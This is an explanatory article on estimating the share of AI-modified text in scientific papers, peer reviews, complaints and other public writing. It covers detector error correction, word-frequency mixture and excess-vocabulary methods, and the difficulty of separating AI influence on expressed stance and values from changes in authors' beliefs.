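# Estimating AI's influence on the values expressed in public writing

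## Three quantities: AI use, expressed stance and belief

A language model is an AI system that produces or revises text. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have used such systems to write letters, school essays, scientific papers, news articles and web pages, often without labeling them. To measure how common this is, researchers study a corpus, which is a collection of texts such as all the letters a newspaper printed in a year or all the abstracts in a medical database. They estimate what share of the corpus is AI-modified, meaning that a language model generated or substantially revised the text. Many of these estimates rely on word frequencies, because language models use certain words much more often than people do.

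The central question is whether methods that detect word choice can also detect a shift in values. Answering it requires separating three quantities that discussions of "AI's influence on public writing" tend to treat as one: the share of the text that is AI-modified, the change in the stances the text expresses, and the change in what its authors believe.

### How people write with language models

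"Writing with AI" covers several different acts. Some people type a line of instructions and publish the output unchanged. Others ask for a draft and rework it, write the whole text and ask for a polish, or write in Turkish and ask for English. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sorts writing requests into five kinds: editing or critiquing a text the user provides, translating, producing an argument or summary, personal writing, and fiction. In this scheme, editing, translation and summary requests start from the user's own material, while personal writing and fiction call for new text. *What does it mean to use AI critically?* (2026), a study of students, makes a similar distinction between generating a draft and revising one.

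Whether a model polishes a text or writes it matters a good deal for the positions the text takes. A person who asks for a polish has usually made up their mind, while one who asks for "a letter to the paper about the toll" can leave the position up to the model.

Polishing also varies in degree. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, study eight kinds of edit: grammar, fluency, clarity, tone, paraphrase, added detail, structure and concision. They measure the amount of change with an edit ratio, which is the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the original into the edited version, divided by the length of the longer version. Unedited text scores 0, and they assign a score of 1 to text generated entirely by a model. Because so much writing falls between the two, *MixDetect* (2026) measures the degree of AI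 editing instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. But an edit ratio counts changed words regardless of their meaning, so changing "oppose" to "support" in a 200-word letter reverses the letter's position while giving a ratio of only 0.005.

Researchers also set different thresholds for calling text "AI-modified". *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) counts only changes that go beyond spell-checking and minor updates to the writing. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines its category more loosely, as text that people generate or revise with language models. Comparing percentages from different studies therefore requires checking the threshold each one uses.

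### Why a share is easier to estimate than a verdict

The obvious way to find the share is to run a detector, a program that scores one text at a time, over every document and count the positives. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, explains why verdicts on single texts can be unreliable. A short text contains too little evidence, and for a single word the question is meaningless. When a person edits an AI draft, the right answer becomes unclear. Different detectors give conflicting results on the same essay, and a detector trained on older models may fail on newer ones. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) adds that wherever student writing and AI output overlap, a detector that has only the submitted text cannot reduce false accusations without missing more AI text. Hao still defends careful use of detectors, particularly in supervised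 exams with known prompts, and opposes banning them outright.

A detector's sensitivity is the share of true cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged. If 100 of 1,000 letters are AI-modified, a detector with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent flags 90 of them, along with 45 of the 900 human-written letters. A third of the flagged letters are therefore false positives, and the raw count gives an AI-modified share of 13.5 percent instead of the true 10 percent.

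The true share is still easy to recover, even though nobody knows which 45 letters the detector wrongly flagged. If α is the share of AI-modified letters, the flagged share must equal 0.90α + 0.05(1 − α). Setting that to 0.135 gives α = 0.085 / 0.85 = 0.10.

This correction works only if the two error rates are right for the corpus being studied. Suppose the specificity on these letters is actually 92 percent. The detector would then flag 162 letters, and the correction, still assuming 95 percent, would return about 13 percent. A bigger corpus would reduce the random error but not this one. Visokay and colleagues therefore estimate false-positive rates from web pages collected before 2022, when AI text was rare, and let the rates differ by language, text length and type of site. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) uses essays from before ChatGPT for the same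 purpose.

A method can classify a high percentage of documents correctly and still give a badly biased estimate of the share in each category, as Hopkins and King (2010) pointed out in *A Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*. In *An Improved Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, Jerzak, King and Strezhnev (2023) give the extreme example of the rule "war never occurs", which is right for over 99 percent of country pairs in any given year but useless for estimating how common war is. They also give the everyday example of spam filters. Designers tune these to avoid losing real mail, so the spam folder understates how much spam arrives. Conversely, a mediocre classifier gives an accurate share if its errors in one direction cancel its errors in the other.

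Liang and colleagues fit a mixture model to the whole corpus rather than classifying each text. The model treats the corpus as a blend of human and AI-modified text in unknown proportions.

### Letters about a road toll

An invented example shows how the three quantities can change separately. A town tries out a toll on its ring road over the summer. The local newspaper prints 1,000 letters about the toll in spring and another 1,000, by the same people, in autumn. Every author also gives a truthful private answer about the toll, which no newspaper archive contains. In spring, nobody uses a chatbot, and the printed letters match the private answers. The first row of the table shows spring, and each row below it shows a different possible autumn.

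| What happened | AI-modified letters | Letters for / neutral / against | Authors for / neutral / against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 0% | 40 / 20 / 40 | 40 / 20 / 40 |
| A chatbot smooths the prose | 30% | 40 / 20 / 40 | 40 / 20 / 40 |
| The paper starts printing employers' names | 0% | 40 / 30 / 30 | 40 / 20 / 40 |
| Some opponents secretly come to like the toll | 0% | 40 / 20 / 40 | 50 / 20 / 30 |
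| A chatbot softens objections | 30% | 40 / 30 / 30 | 40 / 20 / 40 |
| Some opponents become undecided; a chatbot smooths the prose | 30% | 40 / 30 / 30 | 40 / 30 / 30 |

Using AI to smooth the prose of letters changes only the AI share. When the newspaper prints employers' names, a hundred opponents of the toll who work for the council write more diplomatically, so the expressed stance shifts although no one has used a chatbot or changed their mind. Belief alone changes if a hundred members of a motorists' club come to enjoy the quiet road but still write against the toll, as they may, because that is what the club does.

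The last two rows have the same AI share and the same balance of published opinion. In the first, a chatbot turned a hundred objections into "there are arguments on both sides". In the second, a hundred people really did become undecided, and the chatbot only tidied their sentences. Someone who has only the archive, and sees AI use and moderation rise together, can't tell which of the two happened.

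The chatbot's effect on expression is the difference between each printed letter and the letter the same author would have sent without it. Even that unassisted letter may not show what the author believes, since the council employees would have been diplomatic either way. Nobody can observe these unassisted letters, so any estimate has to reconstruct them, for instance with a stance transition matrix, a table of how often AI revision changes each stance into each of the others.

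Measuring belief requires a different kind of evidence, usually from asking the author directly. For *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (2021), researchers surveyed people who also supplied their Twitter handles, then sorted their answers into the same three categories (pro, anti, neutral) that analysts use for posts. Corpora of public writing rarely come with such a survey.

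### What a stance is

A stance is whether a text is for, neutral toward or against a stated proposition. Burnham (2023), in *Stance Detection*, describes it as how an individual would answer the proposition. An analyst can label only the answer that a reader with the right background would infer from the text. The two answers are the same for sincere authors but differ for the motorists' club.

Stance differs from tone. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) gives the example "The policy is harsh but necessary", which sounds negative but supports the policy. A program that counts negative words would misclassify it as opposition. Stance also depends on the proposition, so a letter can oppose a toll but favour the bus lane it will pay for. Context matters too. In Burnham's example, American conservatives understand "come and take it" as support for gun ownership,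 although the phrase doesn't mention guns.

*Stance Quantification* (Küçük, 2021) gives the usual stance labels as favor, against and neither, and notes that some researchers add a separate neutral class. Without that class, a letter that weighs the toll and finds it a close call gets the same label, "neither", as a letter about potholes. If chatbots make people's letters more balanced, a scheme that merges these two kinds of letter will obscure that change.

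Researchers use programs to label millions of texts because there are too many to read by hand. A stance classifier is a program trained on labelled examples to assign stance labels. An AI judge is a language model that labels or scores texts in response to a prompt. According to Burnham, a trained classifier gives reproducible results but needs new examples for each new proposition, whereas a prompted model needs only a plain-language description of the task, but its results are harder to reproduce. Chatterji and colleagues used AI judges to sort ChatGPT messages by topic and purpose, and checked the prompts by comparing the resulting labels with human labels on a public set of conversations.

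Like an AI detector, a classifier that finds "against" letters has a sensitivity (the share of real objections it catches) and a specificity (the share of other letters it correctly leaves unflagged). Missed objections and false positives both affect the raw count of objections. If sensitivity is lower for letters that a chatbot has rewritten in politer language, opposition will appear to decline even when the rewriting preserves every objection.

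### Why values are harder to label

An expressed value is a priority or moral commitment that a text conveys, whether or not its author holds it. Much of the research draws on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defined values as "trans-situational goals, varying in importance, that serve as guiding principles" for a person or group. His original list has ten values, including security, tradition, benevolence and self-direction.

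The values a text expresses can change independently of its stance. Suppose a letter opposing a road toll reads "I won't have the council telling me how to get to work". A chatbot asked to make it more persuasive might return "The toll places an unfair burden on low-paid commuters". Both versions oppose the toll, so even a perfect stance classifier would record no change. But the first appeals to personal freedom and the second to fairness to the poor. If chatbots changed thousands of letters this way, the public argument would shift even though the number of letters for and against the toll stayed the same.

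Labelling that change is difficult partly because there is no single proposition to answer. One text can express several values at once, and Schwartz's theory places values on a circular continuum, where neighbouring values blend into each other. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) had annotators pick the most prominent value in each text, while allowing that texts near a boundary support a plausible second reading. *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (2024) separates whether a text expresses a value at all from whether it upholds or violates that value. For example, a letter mocking "our sacred right to sit in traffic" is about freedom but does not argue for it.

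*Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025) defines value expression as the extent to which a post expresses attributes associated with a value, and argues that people can validly disagree about it. Its example is a post saying that not every disability is visible. The post plainly expresses equality and not tradition, but whether it also expresses humility (being slow to judge what you cannot see) depends on the reader. This is a problem for measurement because sensitivity and specificity both presuppose a correct label. Where readers legitimately differ, an error rate describes agreement with a particular group of readers, and the researcher has to say which group.

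### Other causes that move at the same time

Even with perfect labels, we would not know whether AI use caused a change in expressed stance. A confounder is another cause, such as an election or a platform rule, that changes the corpus at the same time as AI use. Suppose the newspaper replaces posted letters with an online form, and younger people start to write in. If they use chatbots more and drive less than the older correspondents, AI use and support for the toll will rise together, although no chatbot altered anyone's opinion or letter.

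One remedy is to compare like with like. Visokay and colleagues adjust central and peripheral websites to the same mix of domain type, language and text length before comparing their AI use. This works only for characteristics that were recorded, so the newspaper could adjust for age only if it had asked its correspondents for theirs.

Changes in word use are easier to attribute to AI than changes in expressed stance. When "meticulous" suddenly becomes common across thousands of unrelated texts, language models are by far the most likely cause. But support for a road toll can rise because of an election, a new comment form, a quieter street or a chatbot, and the published letters would look much the same in each case.

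## Estimating the AI-modified share from word frequencies

Two main methods estimate the AI-modified share from word counts. A mixture estimator finds the blend of known human and known AI text samples that best matches the word frequencies in the corpus. The excess vocabulary method compares the corpus's word frequencies with their own past trend, so it needs no AI sample.

### The mixture estimator

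Liang and colleagues designed their estimator for peer reviews, the reports in which researchers judge papers submitted to a conference. They studied ICLR and NeurIPS, two large machine learning conferences, along with CoRL (robotics) and EMNLP (language processing). Their human text was about 40,000 reviews for ICLR 2018 to 2022, all written before ChatGPT's release. For the AI text, they gave GPT-4 papers and a review form to fill in. They used the June 2023 version because it was the one available to reviewers at the time.

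They then split both collections into sentences and counted adjectives, because other parts of speech gave less stable results. They left out technical terms. An adjective's probability under the reference distribution P is the share of human sentences that contain it, and its probability under Q is the share of AI sentences that contain it.

The probability of a whole sentence x under P is a long product. For every adjective on the list, it includes the adjective's probability if the sentence contains it, and one minus that probability if the sentence doesn't. Q(x) works the same way. If a share α of the corpus comes from Q and the rest from P, the probability of sentence x is (1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x). The estimate is the value of α that makes the whole corpus most probable, meaning the one that gives the largest sum, over all sentences, of

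log((1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)).

The calculation is simplest with a single word. Suppose a word appears in 1 percent of human sentences, 5 percent of AI sentences and 1.6 percent of sentences in the target corpus. Then the AI-modified share α satisfies 0.01(1 − α) + 0.05α = 0.016, so α = 0.006 / 0.04 = 15 percent. As with the detector's flagged letters, the estimated share is correct even though many of the sentences containing the word (0.85 of the 1.6 percentage points) are human.

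An estimate based on one word is imprecise. In a corpus of 10,000 sentences, 160 would contain the word, and sampling variation alone would give a 95 percent interval of roughly 9 to 21 percent for the AI-modified share. Using many adjectives narrows the interval, but multiplying their probabilities assumes that they occur independently. A sentence with two words like the one above counts as 25 times more likely under Q than under P, even if the two words nearly always appear together and the second adds almost no information.

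### Tests on mixtures of known composition

Liang and colleagues tested the estimator on mixtures of AI reviews and human reviews that they had kept out of the training data, with the AI share set at levels from 0 to 25 percent. On ICLR reviews, the estimate was 1.6 percent when the true share was 0, 10.5 percent when it was 10, and 23.3 percent when it was 25. Errors stayed within 2 percentage points for NeurIPS and 2.4 for CoRL.

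These errors are small but systematic. The method overestimates the AI-modified share when there is little AI text and underestimates it when there is a lot. The statistical interval around the 1.6 percent estimate was only ±0.1, so it excluded the true value of zero. The narrow intervals for the real results (±0.2 for ICLR 2024) therefore leave out most of the uncertainty.

Classifying sentences one at a time did far worse on the same mixtures. One off-the-shelf detector marked about 99 percent of sentences as AI whatever the true share, and another marked about 0.2 percent. Estimates from a classifier trained on the same reviews did rise with the true share, but when that share was 25 percent, they were only 18.8 percent on ICLR and 13.8 percent on NeurIPS.

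The mixtures were an easy test in one respect, because their AI reviews came from the same model and prompt as Q. When the team changed the prompt, the estimate was still close, at 22.2 percent for a true share of 25 percent. Changing the model had a larger effect. With Q built from the older GPT-3.5 and the mixtures from GPT-4, the estimate for a true share of 10 percent was 14.7 percent on ICLR, and the largest error on NeurIPS was 5.4 points.

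The one-word example shows how that can happen. Suppose the model people actually use puts the word in 7 percent of its sentences rather than 5. In a corpus with a true AI share of 10 percent, the word would then appear in 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6 percent of sentences, and an analyst who assumed 5 percent would again estimate the AI share at 15 percent.

### Results for conference reviews

On real reviews, the estimate for ICLR rose from 1.6 percent in the last round before ChatGPT to 10.6 percent in the first round after it. NeurIPS rose from 1.9 to 9.1 percent and CoRL from 2.4 to 6.5 percent. EMNLP had no earlier reviews to compare, but its 2023 figure was the highest, at 16.9 percent. Reviews for the Nature family of journals, for which the team fitted a separate model, rose only from 1.0 to 1.6 percent. All of these figures are shares of sentences, not of whole reviews.

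The estimate also varied in ways that make sense if it tracks AI use. At ICLR it was 11.3 percent for reviews submitted in the last three days before the deadline and 8.8 percent for earlier ones. It was 13.3 percent for reviewers who never replied to the papers' authors, and 3.6 percent for those who replied at least four times. However, hurried or disengaged reviewers may write differently even without a chatbot, and Liang and colleagues make no causal claim.

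The estimate was also higher (13.1 against 7.2 percent) among the reviews that most resembled the other reviews of the same paper. This could be a sign that models make reviewers' judgments more alike. Shared phrasing could also explain some or all of the difference, because the similarity measure, which compares numerical summaries of the texts, responds to wording as well as content.

### What the estimate counts as AI-modified

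Light proofreading barely raises the estimate of α. When the team had ChatGPT correct the grammar of human reviews with as little change as possible, the estimate rose from 1.5 to 2.2 percent for ICLR, and by similar amounts for NeurIPS and CoRL. A corpus in which every author used a chatbot only to proofread would therefore look almost entirely human. That suits a study of who delegates their writing to AI, but neither α nor the edit ratio would detect a one-word change that reverses a text's position.

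Text that a model expands from notes, by contrast, counts fully toward the estimate. Liang and colleagues had a model reduce human reviews to outlines and then expand the outlines into full reviews. When these made up 10 percent of a mixture of ICLR reviews, the estimate was 10.6 percent. The estimate therefore doesn't distinguish reviewers who decided every point and had ChatGPT write the sentences from those who let ChatGPT decide the points too. The team thinks much of the use it measured could be reviewers having ChatGPT write up their own points.

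The estimate also depends on which words the analyst counts and whether the unit is the sentence or the whole review. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2026) gives the estimates for each choice. The NeurIPS columns in the table below are from before ChatGPT, when the true share was close to zero.

| Counted | NeurIPS 2019 | NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2024 | EMNLP 2023 |
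|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverbs, by sentence | 0.7% | 1.8% | 9.1% | 11.7% |
| Adjectives, by sentence | 1.7% | 1.9% | 10.6% | 16.9% |
| Nouns, by sentence | 2.1% | 3.8% | 12.5% | 25.5% |
| Verbs, by sentence | 1.4% | 2.4% | 13.5% | 20.6% |
| Whole reviews | 0.3% | 3.7% | 16.3% | 24.0% |

Every row shows a sharp rise after ChatGPT's release, so we can safely conclude that reviewers had started to use it. The share of AI-modified text is much less certain. The estimates differ partly because the last row gives the share of reviews that contain a substantial amount of AI text. But the sentence-level rows are all meant to measure the same thing, and for EMNLP they range from 11.7 to 25.5 percent.

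### Excess vocabulary

The mixture estimator needs a Q, which requires guessing which models people use and how they prompt them. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) use a method that doesn't need a Q. They borrowed the idea from studies of excess mortality, which compare deaths in a pandemic year with the number predicted from earlier years. They analyzed 15.1 million English abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers.

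For each word, they calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained it. To predict the 2024 share, they doubled the change from 2021 to 2022 and added it to the 2022 share. They didn't use 2023 data because ChatGPT could already have affected it. If a word's share fell from 2021 to 2022, they used its 2022 share as the prediction, which makes the estimate of any excess conservative.

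Suppose a word appears in 4.0 percent of abstracts in 2021 and 4.2 percent in 2022. Its expected share for 2024 is 4.6 percent. If the observed share is 9.2 percent, the gap is 4.6 percentage points and the ratio is 2. The two measures highlight different words. Rare words can have very high ratios. In 2024, "delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected, and "showcasing" almost 11 times. Large gaps occur among common words such as "potential", which was 5.2 points above its expected share, and "crucial", which was 3.7 points above.

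The gap for "potential" implies a minimum AI-modified share. If human writing had stayed on trend, the surplus abstracts, 5.2 percent of the total, must have gone through a language model. A group of words can give a higher minimum, because the analyst can count every abstract that contains at least one of them. But if the group is so large that nearly every human abstract contains at least one of the words, AI use can barely raise that share.

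Kobak and colleagues therefore built two non-overlapping groups of words. The group of 291 rarer words gave a gap of 13.6 points, and the group of ten common words, including "across", "additionally" and "within", gave 13.4. They averaged the two and concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5 percent of the abstracts published in 2024.

The minimum was much higher in some parts of the corpus, reaching 41 percent for computational papers from China. It was 7 percent in the most selective journals (*Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*). A low figure can mean that authors use language models less or that they are better at deleting the telltale words, and the method can't distinguish between the two. Kobak and colleagues suspect that real use across the corpus was closer to the highest figures.

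### Topic words and style words

The method works for any year, so the team could compare ChatGPT's effect on vocabulary with that of earlier events. "Ebola" appeared at almost ten times its expected frequency in 2015, and "zika" at forty times in 2017. Covid affected far more words, with 190 excess words in 2021, but the count reached 454 in 2024, after ChatGPT's release.

The kind of excess word also changed. The team sorted all the excess words by hand into content words and style words, without seeing which year each came from. The Covid words were almost all content words, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir", while the 2024 words were almost all style words. Of the 379 excess style words in 2024, two-thirds were verbs and 14 percent were adjectives.

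The words that express a stance are mostly content words. In the letters about the road toll, words like "unfair", "congestion" and "oppose" would surge if the council doubled the toll, just as "respiratory" surged with Covid.

Topic and style can also shift together. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) compares papers from before and after ChatGPT and finds a significant change in the use of 13 percent of their shared vocabulary, about 9,400 words. To see how much of this change came from language models, it also compares older texts with AI paraphrases of them, which holds the topic fixed. The style changes reappeared in the paraphrases, while other changes in the real papers reflected new research topics.

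### Why the gap is a lower bound

Both methods use the gap between the observed and expected shares of abstracts that contain a marker word. Let p be the share of human abstracts that contain the word, and q the share of AI-modified ones that do. The observed share is (1 − α)p + αq and the expected share is p, so the gap is α(q − p). The mixture estimator divides the gap by q − p to get α. The excess vocabulary method doesn't estimate q, so it uses the gap itself as a lower bound on α, since q − p can't be more than 1.

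The gap leaves out AI-modified abstracts in which the model used none of the marker words, as well as those whose authors would have used one anyway. It can therefore be much smaller than the AI-modified share. In the one-word example, the mixture estimator gave 15 percent, but the gap is 0.6 points, which shows only that at least 0.6 percent of the text is AI-modified.

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, recover part of this loss by dividing the gap between observed and expected frequency by 1 − p. Since q can't be more than 1, q − p can't be more than 1 − p, so the result is a higher minimum that is still safe. In December 2025 the word "these" appeared in 50 percent of the abstracts they studied, against an expected 33 percent, so the new minimum is 0.17 / 0.67, or 25 percent. They then look for a group of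 marker words so broad that almost every AI-modified text contains at least one. For such a group q is close to 1, and the minimum becomes a reasonable estimate of α.

For open-access biomedical papers, this method gives an estimate of 31 percent of abstracts modified by AI in 2024, more than double the earlier minimum. The estimate for full papers in December 2025 is 89 percent, counting any paper in which a model wrote or edited some of the text.

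The team tested the procedure on simulated corpora of 100,000 documents, and every estimate was within 2 points of the true share. However, the simulation took the human word frequencies from its pre-ChatGPT texts, and human use never changed, so the test shows only that the formula works when p is right. With real papers, p is a forecast, and the new formula is more sensitive to errors in it. Suppose a group of words appears in 95 percent of papers, against a forecast of 90 percent. The estimated share is 0.05 / 0.10, or 50 percent. If human authors would have reached 92 percent without AI, the correct share is 0.03 / 0.08, or about 38 percent.

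So even the "lower bound" is conditional. It holds only if people, left to themselves, would have stayed on trend.

### When human writing changes

Human vocabulary was already changing before ChatGPT, and the last row of the table above shows that this can distort an estimate. Measured by whole reviews, the apparent AI share at NeurIPS rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 1.1 percent in 2020, 2.1 percent in 2021 and 3.7 percent in 2022. Hardly any of that can be actual AI use; reviewers had drifted toward words that GPT-4 would later favor. The sentence-level estimate from adjectives stayed between 1.4 and 1.9 percent over the same years, which is a good reason to use it.

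A check of this kind is only possible for the years before ChatGPT. No large public corpus from after 2022 is guaranteed to be free of AI assistance, so analysts have to extrapolate from earlier years, and they have no agreed method for doing so. Kobak and colleagues extend a line from two years of data, and Holzwarth and colleagues from five. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) fits one to the thirteen years from 2010 to 2022. One unusual year can distort a line fitted to a short baseline, while a long baseline can obscure a recent change. Either way, a forecast for 2026 is less reliable than one for 2024.

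People may also pick up the new words from the AI text they read. If human use of the word in our example rose from 1 to 1.3 percent of sentences, the same 1.6 percent in the target corpus would mean an AI share of 8 percent instead of 15. There is some evidence of this in speech, where no chatbot edits the sentences. A researcher who uses "delve" because ChatGPT made it familiar has been influenced by AI, but their writing isn't AI-modified, and we can't distinguish it from AI-modified text by counting words.

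Kobak et al. and Holzwarth et al. both think that such borrowing is smaller and slower than direct editing. They did not measure this, but a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley gives it some support. More than 70 percent of respondents used language models for help with writing, which is roughly what the newer estimates imply.

### When people avoid the notorious words

In March and April 2024, several papers identified words that ChatGPT overuses. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) tracked word frequencies in the abstracts of nearly 1.3 million papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before publication. "Delve", "intricate" and similar words began to appear less often in April 2024, almost as soon as they became widely known as signs of ChatGPT use. "Significant" and "additionally", which ChatGPT also overuses but which are less conspicuous, kept becoming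 more common.

Geng and Trotta argue that the words became less common because authors started deleting them, not because newer models stopped producing them. They reason that a new model would have taken longer to affect published abstracts. The timing of the first drop supports them, since it began before May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model that a rival explanation credits. Authors can also reduce the words by telling a model to avoid them. When Geng and Trotta tried this with four of the words, the model used them much less but didn't drop them completely.

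A word's use can rise and fall for many reasons. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg, 2026) tests how unusual this pattern is, using the 100 words whose use changed most in computer science abstracts in each of nine overlapping three-year windows. Style words that rose and then fell were far more common in 2022–2025 than in any of the eight earlier windows, while topic words showed no comparable jump. The test doesn't show whether style words fell because writers deleted them or because newer models used them less.

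In their theoretical model, if readers penalize AI-sounding words and authors can easily remove them, some authors will use AI more than before, because they can keep its benefits without the penalty. Marker words could therefore become less common while AI use rises.

Authors edit out some AI-associated words more often than others. According to *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025), "underscore" remained the most prominent marker of AI use in full papers, perhaps because "these findings underscore the importance" sounds like normal academic prose. "Delve" and "showcase" seem less academic, and authors are more likely to replace them.

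### When models change

*Beyond Via* (2026) finds that newer models have stopped using "delve" and "intricate", and that models released around the same time differ in their word choices. Most of those it tested have a strong tendency to use "furthermore", but GPT-5 nano does not. By 2026, Q has to describe a mix of models rather than a single AI vocabulary, and nobody outside the companies knows the proportions of that mix.

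In the one-word example, suppose newer models use the word in 3 percent of their sentences rather than 5. A true AI share of 30 percent would then produce the same observed frequency of 1.6 percent (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3), and an analyst using the old Q would report an AI share of 15 percent, half the true figure. AI drafts that people have partly rewritten lower the estimate in the same way, since they also contain fewer marker words than raw output. An α of 15 percent can therefore mean that a model wrote 15 percent of the sentences outright, or that 30 percent of the sentences are half AI-written and half human-written.

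*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examined 44 years of papers from a conference on human–computer interaction. It found that the well-known marker words peaked in 2024 and had fallen back by 2026, while broader features of the prose, such as denser word choice and a wider vocabulary, showed no such reversal. A detector that relied on marker words from 2023 and 2024 would therefore report a decline in AI use even if real use were flat or growing.

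The excess vocabulary method handles this better in one respect, because analysts can search each new year for new excess words without guessing which models people use. It also works in any language with enough older text, and *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) applies it to Korean. A fixed word list will still become outdated, though perhaps slowly. Holzwarth and colleagues reused the 2024 list on abstracts from 2025 and found that almost all of the 379 words were still above their earlier level.

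The mixture estimator requires the analyst to build a new Q, and the result depends a good deal on how they build it. Geng and Trotta made an early estimate of this type in *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?* (2024), building Q from real abstracts that ChatGPT had revised. They counted words that ChatGPT uses less often, such as "is" and "are", as well as words it uses more often. Their estimate for computer science abstracts in early 2024 was 35 percent. The Stanford group behind the peer-review study, using its own prompts and models, estimated 18 percent for the same kind of abstract at almost the same time.

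Geng and Trotta now recommend relying on common words, which nobody thinks to avoid. But ordinary drift in word use distorts estimates from common words much more. For example, a word might appear in 20 percent of human texts and 30 percent of AI texts. If people start using it 5 percent more often, it appears in 21 percent of human texts, and the estimator gives an AI share of 10 percent for a corpus that contains no AI text. For the rare word in the earlier example, at 1 and 5 percent, the same 5 percent increase produces a false share of 1.25 percent. Using many common words helps if some drift up while others drift down, but not if people are already moving toward the models' style, as NeurIPS reviewers were before 2022.

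## Measured shares in papers, reviews, news, social media and the web

Researchers have estimated AI use in most kinds of public writing. They have mostly used word frequencies for scientific papers, complaints and press releases, and detectors for peer reviews, newspapers, Reddit and the web. Only some of the detector-based studies correct for the detector's errors. The published shares range from about 1 percent to 89 percent, and much of that spread comes from differences in what the studies count.

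### Scientific papers

The highest figures come from biomedicine. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 89 percent of full papers and 68 percent of abstracts were AI-modified in December 2025. For 2025 as a whole, their estimates are 77 percent for full papers and 53 percent for abstracts.

Full papers score higher partly because they are longer. A paper counts even if only one section was edited with a model, and a 5,000-word paper gives its authors many chances to use one. To remove the effect of length, the team took a random 255-word passage, about the length of an abstract, from each paper. The December estimate for these passages was only 40 percent. The estimate was 32 percent for passages from methods sections and 68 percent for those from discussion sections, so authors seem to use language models most where they argue for what their results mean.

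Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, scored papers from the same repository, PubMed Central, by how closely their language resembles AI-assisted writing. The average score rose from 0.05 in 2021, which is almost certainly just measurement error, to 0.19 in 2025. The 2025 score is compatible with AI use in 77 percent of papers if most authors use a model for only part of the text.

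A third estimate for 2025, by Kyle Siler, falls between the other two at 57 percent. Siler compared the density of marker words in papers from before and after 2022. Holzwarth and colleagues consider his estimate too low because the method assumes that human and AI-assisted papers never have the same density of marker words.

The share also varies widely between countries. The 2025 estimates for full papers range from 28 percent for first authors based in the UK to 85 percent for those in South Korea. The figure is 37 percent for countries where most people speak English natively and 72 percent for all others.

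### Complaints, press releases and job postings

*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the mixture estimator to non-scientific texts from January 2022 to September 2024: 687,241 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, 537,413 company press releases, 15,919 United Nations press releases and 304 million LinkedIn job postings. Its percentages are shares of text, as in the peer-review study.

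The estimated share for complaints was 1.5 percent before ChatGPT's release, which reflects false positives. It reached 15.3 percent in August 2023 and 17.7 percent a year later. In December 2023, the share reached 24.3 percent for company press releases on the distribution service Newswire and 16.4 percent for those on PRNewswire, which serves larger companies. The share for press releases from UN country teams rose from 3.1 percent in early 2023 to 13.7 percent in the third quarter of 2024.

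In job postings, for which the data end in October 2023, the share was only 3 to 4 percent overall, but 10 to 15 percent for some types of job at small firms founded after 2015. The overall share depends heavily on large firms, which dominate the sample and often reuse old postings.

Complaints are the closest of these texts to opinion writing, since each one argues a case against a company. AI use in complaints was higher in highly urban areas than elsewhere (18.2 versus 10.9 percent). It was also slightly higher in areas with fewer college graduates (19.9 versus 17.4 percent), although the people using AI in those areas may not have been the less educated ones.

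### From flagged texts to an estimated share

The correction used earlier for the flagged letters has a general form:

AI-modified share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The estimated share of AI text is the flagged share minus the false-positive rate, divided by the difference between the rates at which the detector flags AI text and human text. If a detector with 85 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity flags 10 percent of a corpus, the estimated share is 0.09 / 0.84, or 10.7 percent. This is the same formula as the one-word mixture estimator, with the detector's flag in place of the word.

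Which error rate matters more depends on how common AI text is. If the same detector flags only 2 percent of a corpus, the estimate is 1.2 percent, but it falls to zero if the specificity is 98 percent instead of 99. If the detector flags half of the corpus, the same change in specificity lowers the estimate only from 58.3 to 57.8 percent. A sensitivity of 70 percent instead of 85 would raise it from 58.3 to 71 percent.

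### Peer reviews

Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran every ICLR 2026 peer review through EditLens, a detector that grades text on a five-step scale from fully human to fully AI-generated. Emi works for Pangram Labs, which makes the detector. EditLens graded 15,899 reviews, or 21 percent, as fully AI-generated, and more than half as having at least some AI involvement.

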